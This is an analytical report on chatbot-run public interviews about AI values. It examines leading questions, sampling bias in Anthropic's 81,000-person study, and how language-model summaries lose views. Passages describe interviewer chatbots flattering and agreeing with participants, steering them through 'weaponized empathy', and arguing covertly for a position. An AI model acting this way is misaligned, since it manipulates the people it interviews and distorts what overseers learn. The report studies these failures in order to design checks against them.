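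Day was not an interviewer, and a chatbot that asks about values directly should do better on subjects that would otherwise never come up. But there may be a limit to what general questions can reveal. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) describes hour-long AI interviews that covered ten areas of psychology, with one open question and three to five follow-ups on each. It concludes that interviews bring out a person's traits but not their decision policies, meaning how they choose in particular cases. Knowing that the bus driver is cautious doesn't show whether she wants a chatbot to explain her father's pills, so an interviewer has to ask her about that.

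### Leading remarks

A chatbot can lead someone toward an answer without any attempt to persuade them. Anugraha and colleagues define a leading question as one that introduces new content, assumes something, or evaluates what the person just said. Asking the bus driver about warning labels, which she had not mentioned, would introduce new content. Asking why the chatbot's carelessness upset her would assume that it was careless and that she was upset. Replying "Good point, chatbots should always send people to a doctor" would evaluate her answer and restate it in a more extreme form.

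The chatbot in Zhang and colleagues' study also affirmed a student's views, in an interview about AI. When the student said that companies might use AI to train new employees, the chatbot praised the "great examples" and added that AI "could definitely speed up learning processes". It then asked about possible downsides, and after the student described some, it told them they were right about those too.

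This chatbot was too agreeable rather than biased in favor of AI. Agreement can still distort an interview. A person thinking aloud may take it as a reason to stop doubting, and the researchers then record a firmer opinion than the person began with. Zhang and colleagues distinguish praise for someone's effort, which can encourage them to say more, from support for their claim, which supplies an opinion. Both would count as leading under Anugraha and colleagues' definition. Ivey and colleagues define leading differently, by whether a remark suggests a desired answer, contains an assumption or steers the person. Rates of leading questions are therefore hard to compare across studies.

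In the German study, respondents rated the interviewer as impartial. This is mildly reassuring, but people may not notice when a question has influenced them. Everyone also took the AI interview before the standard survey, so Wuttke and colleagues could not tell whether the interview had changed their survey answers. Giving half the respondents the survey first would have tested this directly. The order of questions within an interview can also affect answers, which matters for Anthropic's 81,000 interviews too.

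Human interviewers lead people too, but a large project usually employs many interviewers, whose different habits partly cancel out, whereas a single model has the same habits in every conversation. Suppose 48% of people support a rule, and one slanted question moves another 4% from no to yes. The study will show 52% support whether it interviews 500 people or 80,000, and the larger sample will only make the false majority look more certain.

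### Signing off on the model's words

A model can also influence the result after the last question, when it writes a summary and asks the person to approve it. Finding fault with a polished text they didn't write is harder for people than answering a question. They may not remember exactly what they said, or may prefer the model's version because it sounds wiser. That may be why "loyalty and blessing" stayed on the card of the woman who discussed abortion in the moral-graph trial.

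People may approve a summary without reading it. In Gheyi and colleagues' study, participants asked the chatbot for a summary and submitted it themselves. One of the 66 submissions contained no interview content, only an offer by the chatbot to organize some. Three others were excerpts from the conversation instead of the summary. The researchers did not systematically collect full transcripts, so they could not check whether the other summaries were accurate.

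Yun and colleagues recommend adding some friction, so that people have to think before they agree. A chatbot could ask for the person's own view first, show how uncertain it is, give reasons for and against its conclusion, and quote the messages it relied on. Quoting messages would have helped the man who seemed not to care about his country's security, since there were none to quote. For a values card, the program could show the person's words beside each line and mark any line that has none.

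### Deliberate persuasion

An organizer could also sway participants deliberately by telling the chatbot to argue for a position while it asks questions. Interviews would suit this because they may stay on one subject for ten minutes or more and participants have little reason to expect an argument. A chatbot without such instructions probably has less influence, but the experiments on interview quality did not measure that influence.

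To measure how much a chatbot interview changes people's minds, researchers would need to randomly assign people to a neutral interviewer, one with a known slant, or no interview, and then compare their opinions. The group with no interview is needed because even a neutral conversation can change someone's mind by making them think. Such change is often welcome in a public consultation, but the organizers should know how much of it there is before they describe the results as what the public already believed.

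Yun and colleagues use the term "weaponized empathy" for when a chatbot sounds understanding while steering someone or extracting information. An interviewer is well placed to do this because it learns what matters to the person during the conversation. A model can then tailor its words to those concerns, as GPT-4 did with the stories in the moral-graph trial.

### Would people criticize a chatbot to its face?

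Years of research cited by Tirumala and colleagues suggest that people may be more forthcoming about sensitive subjects in automated surveys than with human interviewers. Some respondents in *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), a field test of a 30-minute phone survey, were more comfortable with an AI interviewer than with a human one. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 5 of the 15 students said they felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody seemed to be watching or judging them. One student who spoke English as a second language liked that the chatbot never seemed confused or impatient.

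Comfortable people do not always say more. Another student in that study felt no need to go into depth because no one was there to care about the answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that without a human listener, people find it easier to reveal something but feel less obliged to explain it. An interview about values needs that explanation. For example, a man may readily admit that he asks a chatbot about his marriage but not bother to say what he would want it to refuse.

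Chatbots may also bring back some of the pressure to give acceptable answers. Tirumala and colleagues cite an experiment in which a more conversational chatbot led people to disclose more about themselves, but also slightly increased their tendency to present themselves in a good light. Unlike a plain form, a chatbot that thanks people and praises their examples may make some of them feel they should be nice in return.

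This is especially awkward when the chatbot's maker is the subject, as when Claude interviews people about AI on behalf of Anthropic. Some people may soften their criticism out of politeness, and some may worry about who will read it. In Gheyi and colleagues' study, where people used their own ChatGPT accounts, 23% mentioned privacy concerns, and 17 of Yun and colleagues' 20 participants worried about companies building profiles of people's values. Others may exaggerate their complaints because they finally have the company's attention. These effects could partly cancel out, but there is no reason to assume they do.

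The choice of interviewer can also affect how people see the organizer. Several students told Zhang and colleagues, unprompted, what they thought of AI job interviews, and one said that such an interview suggests the company "didn't have time to sit down". People might think the same of a developer that uses a chatbot to ask for their views on its rules. Those most likely to think so may decline to take part, which would leave the developer with the opinions of people who don't mind being interviewed by a chatbot.

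An experiment could measure the effect of the maker's name fairly easily. The organizers would use the same model and questions for everyone, but tell some participants that the interview was for the company that made the model and others that it was for a university. Both statements would have to be true, and they could be if the two organizations ran the study together. If the university's participants were more critical, the company could estimate how much politeness or caution was softening the criticism it received.

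### Building checks into a study

The easiest precaution is a neutral interview prompt. Wuttke and colleagues told their interviewer to take no position and to ask follow-ups that let people elaborate without pushing them toward an answer. Before the study began, team members also posed as difficult respondents, for instance by giving nonsensical answers or trying to sabotage the interview. But the stacked questions in Zhang and colleagues' study show that a model may fail to follow even a simple instruction. Zhang and colleagues propose a second check on each question before the participant hears it, which would add some delay. The same check could look for leading remarks. AInterviewer allows fixed wording for the main questions, which avoids part of the problem.

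Simulated participants can help find faults early. Ivey and colleagues tested their five interviewers on participants played by a language model and compared the results with those from real people. Across 12 measures, the average correlation was 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match. The simulations reproduced the repetitive questioning but were worse at predicting comfort (a correlation of 0.60), partly because simulated people tend to say outright when they don't want to discuss something. Simulations can therefore replace some early trials, but only real participants can show whether an interview makes people uncomfortable.

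Testing several models guards against the quirks of any one. When OpenAI released GPT-5 shortly before the German study, Wuttke and colleagues tried it with the prompts they had developed for GPT-4o. The interviews went off topic and included so many follow-up questions that they became far too long, so the researchers kept GPT-4o. A company can also withdraw a model partway through a project. This happened during the research for *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, so the second group of participants had a different interviewer from the first. Guven and colleagues favor models that researchers can run on their own computers, because nobody else can change them.

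Organizers could also randomly assign participants to interviewers built on models from different companies. If one model's participants were much more relaxed about AI than another's, the interviewer would be the likely cause. Detecting a ten-point difference on a yes-or-no question takes about 400 people per model, and a five-point difference takes about 1,600. Most academic studies can't recruit that many people, but a developer that can interview tens of thousands could do so easily.

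Comparing models would not reveal a slant that they all share, such as a tendency to agree with whatever people say. To detect one, the study needs some interviews by skilled humans, with participants again assigned at random. Human interviewers have slants of their own, so a difference between the groups would not prove that the chatbot was at fault, but researchers could use it to decide which transcripts to read closely. They should also tell both groups the same thing about who will see their answers. Otherwise, a difference could come from what people were told about privacy rather than from who interviewed them.

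Finally, researchers can ask people the main questions again a few weeks later, on a plain form without the chatbot. Some people will have changed their minds for ordinary reasons, so a second group that was never interviewed should answer the same form twice. If the interviewed group drifts back toward their pre-interview views and the second group shows no similar change, the interview probably swayed people temporarily. Researchers could also show each person several values cards, including their own, without saying which is theirs. Someone who can't pick out their own card probably approved it because it read well.

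## What did Anthropic's 81,000 interviews show, and whom do such studies miss?

In one week of December 2025, 80,508 Claude users told a version of Claude set up to interview them what they wanted from AI and what they feared. Their answers give a detailed picture of what willing Claude users think, but they are a poor guide to what everyone else wants, because nobody without an account could take part. Anthropic also didn't ask participants to decide how a model should behave, so the answers contain no such decisions.

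### A trial run with paid professionals

Before inviting its users, Anthropic tried the tool, Anthropic Interviewer, on 1,250 professionals: 1,000 from the general workforce, 125 scientists, and 125 creative workers, mostly writers and visual artists. Anthropic recruited them through crowdworker platforms, where people do small online tasks for pay, and accepted only people whose main job was not crowdwork.

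In an accompanying survey, 86% of the general group said AI saved them time. In the interviews, 69% of the group mentioned the stigma of using AI at work, which a question about time would miss. One fact-checker had kept quiet while a colleague talked about hating AI.

People's accounts of how they use AI did not match Anthropic's usage records. In the interviews, 65% said AI mainly helped them with tasks, and 35% said it mostly did the tasks for them. In Anthropic's earlier analysis of real Claude conversations, the split was 47% to 49%. The two groups of people were different, and some users may rework Claude's output after the chat ends, which the records wouldn't show. But some participants may also have overstated their own role because they liked to think of themselves as in charge.

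Of the 1,250 participants, 97.6% rated their satisfaction with the interview at 5 or more out of 7, and 99% said they would recommend the format. Because nearly all the ratings were high, they are of little use for telling good interviews from mediocre ones.

Anthropic published all the transcripts, with participants' consent and some details redacted. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) then showed that language models with web search could re-identify some of the scientists and recover some of the redacted information. A scientist's description of an unusual project is a strong clue to their identity for anyone who can search for it. According to the paper, the interviewer had also assured people in the general group that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed to you". People who could lose a job over an honest answer now have a good reason to decline future interviews,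 and organizers won't hear their reasons for declining.

### One week in December

For the public study, Anthropic showed a pop-up in Claude.ai to people with a Free, Pro or Max account who had signed up at least two weeks earlier. That left out newcomers and anyone who used Claude only through an employer's account. The study probably also missed most people who didn't open the site that week.

According to Hybrid Horizons' *What do you want from AI?*, the interview had four main questions. The interviewer first asked what the person had last used a chatbot for, and then "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" The last two questions were whether AI had ever taken a step toward that vision and whether it could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value".

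Claude asked everyone these questions and chose the follow-ups. When people talked about productivity, it asked what they hoped productivity would make possible. Many then talked about life outside work. Anthropic quotes an office worker in Colombia who had recently been able to cook with their mother "instead of finishing tasks".

The follow-up question was useful, since a form would have recorded only "more efficient at work." It also affected the totals, because people who are asked for a deeper hope will usually give one, and wanting time with family sounds better than wanting an empty inbox. If the interviewer had accepted first answers, more people would probably have been counted under work and fewer under free time.

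Claude-powered classifiers sorted the transcripts afterward, giving each person one main hope and as many worries as they had raised.

| Main hope | Share | What people had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Professional excellence | 18.8% | Handing over routine tasks to concentrate on harder work |
| Personal transformation | 13.7% | Growth, better health or emotional support |
| Life management | 13.5% | Help with schedules, planning and mental load |
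| Time freedom | 11.1% | More time for family, hobbies and rest |
| Financial independence | 9.7% | Income or security |
| Societal transformation | 9.4% | Progress on disease, poverty or climate |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% | Starting or growing a business |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% | A patient teacher |
| Creative expression | 5.6% | Making games, films, books or music |

Most of these are personal wishes, as one would expect from a question about what AI would do "for you". When Anthropic surveyed a representative sample of Americans in the same months, 48% chose curing disease as one of their top three hopes from a list of 17. The two studies had different participants, but the list also reminded people of disease, which a question about a magic wand may not do.

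The study's most favorable result came from the third question, which asked whether AI had ever taken a step toward the person's vision. 81% said yes. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* calls this "a remarkably high fulfilment rate", but a single step at any time was enough for a yes, and people who had never found AI useful would mostly have stopped using Claude before December.

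### Which worries are about a model's behavior?

Participants raised 2.3 worries each on average, and about 11% raised none. Some worries were mainly about employers, governments or criminals. Others were about what a chatbot does in a conversation, and a developer could address those by changing the model.

| Worry | Share | A question it raises about a model's behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | 26.7% | What should it do when it isn't sure? |
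| Jobs and the economy | 22.3% | Little that a reply can settle |
| Loss of autonomy | 21.9% | When should it decide, and when should it ask? |
| Cognitive atrophy (losing the habit of thinking) | 16.3% | Should it make a student try first? |
| Governance | 14.7% | Little that a reply can settle |
| Misinformation | 13.6% | What persuasive or fake material should it refuse to make? |
| Surveillance and privacy | 13.1% | What should it do with personal details? |
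| Malicious use | 13.0% | Which requests should it refuse? |
| Loss of meaning and creativity | 11.7% | Should it write for people or help them write? |
| Too many restrictions | 11.7% | When is a refusal unjustified? |
| Wellbeing and dependency | 11.2% | Should it send a lonely person to a friend? |
| Sycophancy (agreeing too readily) | 10.8% | When should it contradict the user? |
| Existential risk | 6.7% | How should it respond to human control? |

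The right-hand column lists questions that Anthropic could have asked people but didn't. The most common worry, for example, was unreliability. One Brazilian employee had to take photos to convince an AI that it was wrong. Nobody wants a chatbot like that, so a developer doesn't need to consult the public to decide whether to fix it. Public input would help more in deciding what a model should do when it is 70% sure of an answer. Some people would want the answer with a warning, and others would want the model to say that it doesn't know.

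In Anthropic's study, 37% of participants said at some point in the interview that AI's unreliability got in the way of good decisions, and about four in five of them had experienced this themselves.

Autonomy is harder to turn into a rule because it covers such a wide range of concerns. Some were about AI systems making decisions without oversight, and others about employers forcing AI on their staff. A student in Japan felt that Claude was drawing the line between itself and them, and added that even this opinion didn't feel like their own. A model could respond to the student's worry by setting out options before recommending one, but it can do nothing about an employer's policy.

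Nearly equal shares of interviewees complained about excessive restriction and about sycophancy. A chatbot could often address both complaints by refusing fewer questions and disagreeing with people more. But the two conflict when someone wants to complain about their family without being lectured. One American said that Claude had reinforced an inaccurate view of problems in the family and "should have been more critical of me". Another person in the same position might have called that criticism paternalistic.

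Dependence raises a similar conflict. A South Korean user talked to Claude instead of a friend when the friendship became strained, and lost the friend. A rule telling Claude to suggest calling the friend might have helped. The same rule could annoy an Argentine man who talks to an AI at three in the morning while his wife sleeps and his medication takes effect. He already knows that the AI doesn't replace human contact. To write a rule that suits both, a developer would need to ask people like them about each other's cases.

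### Hopes first, then fears

Anthropic says the answers may have been more positive because the participants were active users who had found Claude worth using, and because the interviewer asked about their hopes before their fears. People may also have put less effort into their answers by the last question.

The order matters for one of Anthropic's main conclusions, that optimists and pessimists are mostly the same people. Anthropic found that participants who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as average to fear becoming dependent on it. In its rounded figures, 16% of participants raised emotional support, 12% raised dependence, and 22% raised at least one. So about 6% raised both, compared with the 2% expected if the subjects were unrelated.

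But the last question asked people for developments contrary to the vision they had just described. Someone who had spent five minutes describing the comfort of talking to Claude would naturally think of ways that comfort could go wrong. Anthropic replies that the interview's structure should affect every subject about equally, whereas the overlap ranged from 1.6 to 3.0 times the expected level. This is a fair argument that the structure doesn't explain all of the overlap, but it could still explain a lot of it, because the drawbacks of an AI friend may come to mind faster than those of an AI business partner. With this many participants, Anthropic could have asked half of them about fears first and measured the difference.

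Anthropic's data cleaning may have skewed the sample further. Benn Stancil reports in *Compacting* that the company interviewed 112,846 people and discarded about 32,000 of them (29%) for giving "spammy, unserious, or extremely minimal" answers. Studies have to remove spam, but people who type only a few words per answer may be bored by AI, or writing in a second language on a cheap phone, and the study already includes few such people. A count of the discarded interviews by region and language would show whether the filter removed some groups more than others.

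### What outside critics objected to

Elegant Hack's *Before You Cite That Study* compares Anthropic's first test to polling people at a Tesla dealership about electric cars. The comparison fits the December study well but not the first test, whose participants came from crowdworker platforms. More usefully, the post suggests asking which way a sample leans before deciding what to believe. Heavy users of AI lean toward optimism, so their distrust is better evidence than their optimism. In the first test, trust and reliability were the main barrier to using AI in 79% of the interviews with scientists, and this finding carries more weight because the scientists were already using it.

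But people who like AI won't necessarily answer every question more favorably than the public would. Heavy users see more of a chatbot's mistakes than other people do, so they could be more likely to complain about errors.

The Next Web notes that Anthropic both ran the study and made the chatbot that conducted the interviews. *Anthropic Says Claude Scores Itself Best Claude*, a hostile post on flyingpenguin, complains that Anthropic's staff also wrote a later economics paper based on the same interviews. Anthropic does have a conflict of interest, but it also reported a finding in that paper that doesn't help sell its product, which is that people whom AI had sped up most were more worried about losing their jobs.

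Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), three researchers at Penn State, doubt that a chatbot can do this kind of research at all. Their paper, *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions*, distinguishes qualitative data, such as transcripts, from qualitative inquiry, in which a researcher tries to understand how people make sense of their lives. They argue that an interviewer's background is part of that inquiry. For example, an interviewer who grew up poor may find it easier to talk about debt with a person who did too. Good interviewers also examine how their background affects what people tell them, and publish their reflections so that readers can take that effect into account.

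The argument about rapport is weaker, at least for getting people to talk. In the study's appendix, which Stancil quotes, Anthropic writes that people shared grief, mental health crises and money troubles that its human researchers rarely hear about, and suggests that people risk little socially by being vulnerable with a machine. But Cotter and colleagues want more than candor from an interview, and a chatbot may draw out a painful story and then ask a flat question about it.

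Their complaint about disclosure is harder to answer. Anthropic did not publish the instructions or hypotheses that guided December's follow-up questions. In the first test, it had put its hypotheses about each group of professionals into the interviewer's instructions. Publishing the December instructions would let outsiders check whether similar hypotheses shaped the follow-ups.

Stancil doubts that reading a model's digest of thousands of conversations changes anyone the way hearing people in person can. He compares the study with *Voices of the Poor*, a World Bank project from the late 1990s that sent local researchers into poor communities. Its note-takers often wrote until dawn, and one in Bosnia and Herzegovina cried silently during a discussion. Anthropic's team did describe its work as "viscerally moving", so it may be less detached than he fears. The World Bank's method had another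 advantage, because its researchers went to people who would never have seen a pop-up.

### Where the participants lived

The study had participants in 159 countries, but they were very unevenly spread. Anthropic rounds its regional counts to the nearest thousand, so the shares below are approximate. The population figures are also approximate.

| Region | Participants | Share of participants | Share of world population |
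|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 23,000 | 29% | 5% |
| Western Europe | 15,000 | 19% | 4% |
| East Asia | 10,000 | 12% | 20% |
| Southern and Eastern Europe | 9,000 | 11% | 5% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 8,000 | 10% | 8% |
| South Asia | 5,000 | 6% | 24% |
| Southeast Asia | 3,000 | 4% | 9% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2,000 | 2.5% | 15% |
| Elsewhere | 5,000 | 6% | 10% |

Relative to their share of the world's population, North Americans were overrepresented in Anthropic's study by a factor of about six, and people in Sub-Saharan Africa were underrepresented by about the same factor. A person in North America was therefore roughly 35 times as likely to be in the study as a person in Sub-Saharan Africa.

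The obvious correction is to weight each region's answers by its population, but this changes the result for overall attitudes to AI very little. Anthropic rated 67% of all participants as positive about AI, and the regions ranged only from about 64% in Western Europe to 76% in Sub-Saharan Africa. Weighting by population raises the overall figure to just under 70%.

The distortion within each region is much bigger. About 65% of the North American participants were positive about AI, whereas Roser's review of polls found that more Americans are negative than positive, however pollsters word the question. The questions differ, but such a wide gap is hard to explain without considering that Anthropic interviewed Claude users. Weighting can't correct this, because it only makes some Claude users count more than others.

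The same problem affects the comparisons between regions. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 18% of participants had no worries about AI, compared with 8% in North America. The smaller group had 2,000 people, so chance can't explain the gap. Anthropic offers several explanations, including that its users are probably early adopters and that AI has not yet disrupted as many jobs in poorer countries. But Claude users may be far less typical of Ugandans than of Americans, so some of the gap could come from who has an account in each country rather than from what people there think.

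Comparisons between jobs need similar care. Among the tradespeople interviewed, 45% had learned something useful with AI, and only 4% had seen it erode anyone's thinking. Anthropic reasonably suggests that AI works best when people choose to learn. But tradespeople who use Claude and volunteer to be interviewed about it have probably already chosen to learn a good deal, so they may not represent tradespeople in general.

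### Why a bigger sample doesn't help

Suppose a chatbot has 5 million users and 2 million of them, or 40%, want it to give blunter advice. The company invites everyone to an interview. People who want blunter advice are more willing to talk, so 2.5% of them accept, compared with 1% of the rest. That produces 50,000 interviews with people who want the change and 30,000 with people who don't. The company finds that 62.5% of its 80,000 participants want blunter advice, with a margin of error of about a third of a percentage point.

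The true figure is 40%. If the company repeated the exercise with twice as many users, it would get 62.5% again, with a smaller margin of error. If 500 randomly chosen users all answered, the result would usually fall between 36% and 44%. The company is unlikely to notice the problem, because nearly everyone in both groups ignored the invitation. People who don't use the chatbot had no chance of taking part.

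Surveys of Covid vaccination had a very similar problem. In spring 2021, one survey that recruited Americans through Facebook received about 250,000 responses a week. By the end of May, it estimated that 70% of adults were vaccinated, when the official count was 53% (Harvard, 2021). A Census Bureau survey overestimated the share by 14 percentage points. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues call this the "Big Data Paradox", in which more data makes a biased estimate look more certain.

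A smaller survey can be more accurate than a larger one. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys in India, one with about 25,000 responses at a time and the other with about 2,700. Both were inaccurate, with an average error of 37% for the larger survey and 14% for the smaller, more carefully designed one.

Researchers caught these errors because health agencies had counted the vaccinations. Nobody has an official count of what people want from a chatbot, so an error of 17 points in a study of AI attitudes could go unnoticed.

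A sample of 80,000 is still excellent for finding out what kinds of worry exist, including rare ones. One man's account of an AI that agreed with him too much is evidence that this happens, however he came to be in the study. But the percentages are not a reliable measure of the public's views.

### A panel can match the country and still like AI too much

Many of the academic studies avoid the pop-up problem by recruiting from a paid panel, which lets people who have never used the developer's product take part. The researchers match the panel to the population, but they can do so only on the traits they choose, and these rarely include attitudes to AI.

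For *Chain of Alignment* (2024), Konya, Ovadya and colleagues asked about 600 Americans to set goals for how a chatbot should handle mental health. They recruited participants through Prolific, as the moral-graph trial did. They matched the group to US adults on gender, age and political party, and checked it against other benchmarks afterward.

| | US adults | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 31% | 34% |
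| Republican | 25% | 27% |
| More excited than concerned about AI | 10% | 29% |
| More concerned than excited about AI | 52% | 19% |
| Hispanic | 19% | 6% |
| No religion | 24% | 34% |
| Middle school or less | 10% | 1% |

The panel resembles the country in party makeup but is more enthusiastic about AI. Excited panelists outnumber worried ones by three to two, while nationally worried people outnumber excited ones by five to one. The moral-graph sample, matched on the same traits, probably also leaned toward excitement.

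Whether this lean matters depends on the question. A similar lean inflated support for the medical guidelines in the Collective Dialogues project. But in *Chain of Alignment*, 96% to 98% of the panel supported the final goals, and support was at least 92% in every group the researchers examined, including groups divided by how people felt about AI. A panel with more worried participants would therefore have given nearly the same answer.

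Konya and colleagues could show this because they asked about AI attitudes and reported results for each group. Any chatbot interview could do the same by adding one question. This doesn't help with groups that are almost absent from the sample, though. One percent of 600 is six people, too few to represent every American who left school after eighth grade.

Panel members are also used to answering questions on a screen. Wuttke and colleagues warn that participants in their German study may have been more comfortable with an AI interviewer than the wider public. They want to see the method work on random samples before anyone recommends it for general use.

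Studies without a matched panel can miss far more. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) surveyed people about how AI should develop, but it offered the questions only in English and mostly heard from Europeans in their late twenties to mid-forties. Among participants from the public, 30% worked in technology outside AI, the largest share of any field. Their answers didn't differ detectably from everyone else's, which is somewhat reassuring. But the study could not reach people in rural areas with little access to technology, so the comparison can't show whether their answers would differ.

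### Language, access and pay

The teams that OpenAI funded in 2023 had already run into these problems. Besides noting the optimism of online recruits, OpenAI reported that most teams had serious difficulty recruiting people with poor internet access, because the platforms they tried didn't reach them.

Such people may want different things. Stuff, a South African technology site, describes research with young people in ten lower-income countries, many of whom asked for cheaper data, connections that work well and AI tools that speak their language. Cheaper data is unlikely to come up in interviews conducted by Claude, because every participant already has enough data for a 15-minute chat.

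Chatbot interviews can also fail people who are online if the software gets their words wrong. Rappler's team in the Philippines found that speech recognition tools such as OpenAI's Whisper had trouble with Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon, all major languages there. Letting people speak is the most obvious way to include those who struggle to read or type, but it doesn't work if their speech is transcribed incorrectly. Because the tools' accuracy varies by language, these errors affect speakers of some languages more than others.

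Anthropic's interviews were in text, which avoided transcription errors but required people to read and write. They spanned 70 languages, far more than other projects have managed, but Claude may have asked clumsier follow-up questions in languages it knows less well. Researchers could check this by having native speakers rate a few dozen transcripts per language.

Ubuntu-AI instead built a platform that lets African artists and designers earn money by contributing material about their work and backgrounds for training AI models. Payment addresses an unfairness in asking people to share their views for free, since a company profits from what they contribute and a participant in Lagos may be paying for the mobile data to send it. It also gives people who are indifferent to AI a reason to take part, which could reduce the overrepresentation of enthusiasts. But Ubuntu-AI collected creative work,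 not opinions about how a model should behave, and OpenAI's review gives no figures on whether payment brought in people the other teams had missed.

### What organizers have tried since

Phone surveys reach many people whom websites don't. For UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development*, the polling agency GeoPoll interviewed about 1,000 people per country, mostly by phone. In some countries it dialed random numbers and set quotas for age, gender and education to avoid interviewing only the people who were easiest to reach. It used web surveys in Germany and the United States.

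Random dialing doesn't rely on people volunteering after they see an advertisement or a pop-up, but they can still hang up, and it misses anyone without a phone. Quotas have the same weakness as matched panels, since a caller can fill the quota for older women with those who like talking about technology.

The UNDP survey and Anthropic's survey of Americans had better samples than the December interviews, but they lacked the interviews' open-ended conversation. Rappler also used open-ended conversation and met some people in person, but its groups were too small to represent a country. None of these projects used a chatbot to interview a random sample of the public.

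Anthropic could combine its survey and its interviews without spending much. The survey covered 51,993 Americans and was weighted to match the census. The company could pick 1,000 of them at random, pay enough that even uninterested people agree, and give them the same interview its users had. Geiecke and Jaravel's tool was reported to cost £3 to £4 per person, so at that rate the interviews would cost a few thousand pounds, plus whatever it took to persuade reluctant people. If their worries came out in roughly the same order as the users' worries, the 80,508 interviews would be a better guide to American opinion than they now appear. If not, Anthropic would know which of its interview percentages it should stop citing. Because the survey was conducted online, someone would still have to phone or visit people who aren't online.

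## How are thousands of answers reduced to a few statements, and what is lost?

Nobody can keep 80,000 interviews in mind, so organizers use software to sort the answers into themes and work from those. In tests, language models have been roughly as good as people at deciding which themes an answer mentions. They have sometimes been much worse at noticing when an answer fits none of the listed themes, so unusual views are the most likely to be lost.

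### From an answer to a theme

The common procedure has five steps. First, a language model splits each answer into single claims. The bus driver's answer contains at least two: a chatbot should explain prescribed medicines, and it should not play down a new symptom. Second, a program turns each claim into an embedding, a list of numbers like those the moral-graph team used to find similar values cards. Phrases with similar meanings, such as "call the clinic" and "ring your doctor", get similar lists even if they share no words.

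Third, clustering software groups the claims whose numbers are close. A language model then reads claims from each group and writes a title and short summary for the group. Finally, the program links each summary to the claims behind it and to people's original words, so readers can check it.

An invented example shows how a view can disappear at the third step. Six people say what a chatbot should do when someone asks about their health. For simplicity, each claim gets only two numbers, one for how much it concerns doctors and one for how much it concerns medicines. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, most of which have no meaning that anyone could name.

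| Person | Claim | Doctors | Medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Tell people to call a doctor | 9 | 1 |
| Ben | Always send people with new symptoms to a doctor | 9 | 2 |
| Chloe | Say how soon to see a doctor | 8 | 2 |
| Dee | Stop telling me to see a doctor, the nearest is three hours away | 8 | 1 |
| Eli | Explain what my pills do | 1 | 9 |
| Fay | Put the leaflet into plain words | 2 | 8 |

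Dee's claim is 1 unit away from Ann's and Chloe's, but more than 9 units from Eli's and Fay's. The software therefore makes two groups, which a model titles "Refer people to a doctor" and "Explain medicines". The report states that four of the six people want referrals, but that count includes Dee, who wants fewer. Asking for a third group might not separate Dee from the people who want referrals, because Dee's claim is as close to Ann's as Ann's is to Ben's.

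The numbers in this example show what a claim is about but not the position it takes, and real embeddings can have the same weakness. A reader could find Dee's complaint by opening the quotations under the first theme, but few would get to it if there were 4,000 of them.

A view can also be lost because too few people hold it. Some versions of Talk to the City, an open-source tool for summarizing public opinion, use clustering software called HDBSCAN, according to nishio's notes in *Talk to the City*. HDBSCAN groups similar claims and treats a claim with too few others like it as noise. This removes spam, but it can also remove a new idea that only one person raised.

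### Talk to the City

The AI Objectives Institute, which makes Talk to the City, was one of the groups behind the Recursive Public project. The project team used the tool to group participants' Polis statements by subject, not to interview anyone. Analysts then measured agreement within each subject and found a lot on digital rights and conservation, but much less on geopolitics and security.

The team also had Claude summarize the debate about whether AI should adapt to local cultures. Claude's table gives vote counts for three themes, including that AI should follow universal principles (281 agree, 86 disagree) and that it should adapt to local context (255 agree, 104 disagree). The three themes have 203 votes to disagree in total, but directly below the table, Devine and colleagues list two contested statements that drew 301 between them. The table may leave out those statements or cover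 different participants, or Claude may have got the totals wrong. Researchers checked the automated summaries, but the report doesn't explain the gap. Ordinary software can add up votes reliably, so there is little reason to use a language model for this.

*How can AI be used to inform policymaking?* (Turan and McKenzie, 2024) describes a later version of the tool that works in a different order. A language model first reads all the material and lists topics and subtopics. It then extracts claims from each person's words, files each claim under a subtopic and merges duplicates. Because the model reads Dee's sentence instead of comparing numbers, it can tell that she disagrees with Ann. But if a view fits none of the listed subtopics, the model may put it in the nearest one anyway.

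Merging can also introduce errors. In 2023, the tool summarized five workshops on AI in Taiwan with more than 400 participants. One person had asked whether smart wheelchairs would reduce patients' hospital visits, and another whether technology would mean that fewer people accompany patients. The model combined these into a claim that technology may reduce how often caregivers visit. This confused the patients with their companions and turned two questions into a prediction. Turan and McKenzie could reduce such errors by allowing more subtopics, but the report was already too long to skim.

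In a more careful check in Michigan, the tool processed about eight hours of video interviews with 12 people, most of whom had been in prison. Each participant reviewed the claims that the model had drawn from their interview. Participants flagged 26 of the 529 claims, or 4.9%. Of these, 7 were inaccurate, 4 were under the wrong topic, and 15 were duplicates or claims that participants wanted removed for other reasons.

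This is a low error rate, but it counts only mistakes in the claims the model produced. One woman could not find housing after she left prison and moved into an abandoned house because she felt safest there. She repaired it over several years, and the owner eventually signed it over to her. Turan and McKenzie report that no version of the summary listed her story among the quotations about housing. The theme that people need better access to housing is true to her interview but leaves out what she did about it. To catch such omissions, organizers would have to ask each participant what is missing as well as what is wrong.

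### Consult and the missing themes

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 written responses. Its Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to analyze the responses. Consult drafts a long list of themes for each question and condenses it, officials revise the result, and a language model then labels each response with themes from the revised list. Although the consultations are not about AI behavior and don't use chatbot interviews, they provide some of the best published evidence on how well models sort opinions, because officials have checked tens of thousands of the results.

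*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) tested Consult on responses to a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six reviewers divided the responses, so one person checked Consult's labels for each response and corrected any they disagreed with. They left the labels unchanged for 60% of responses.

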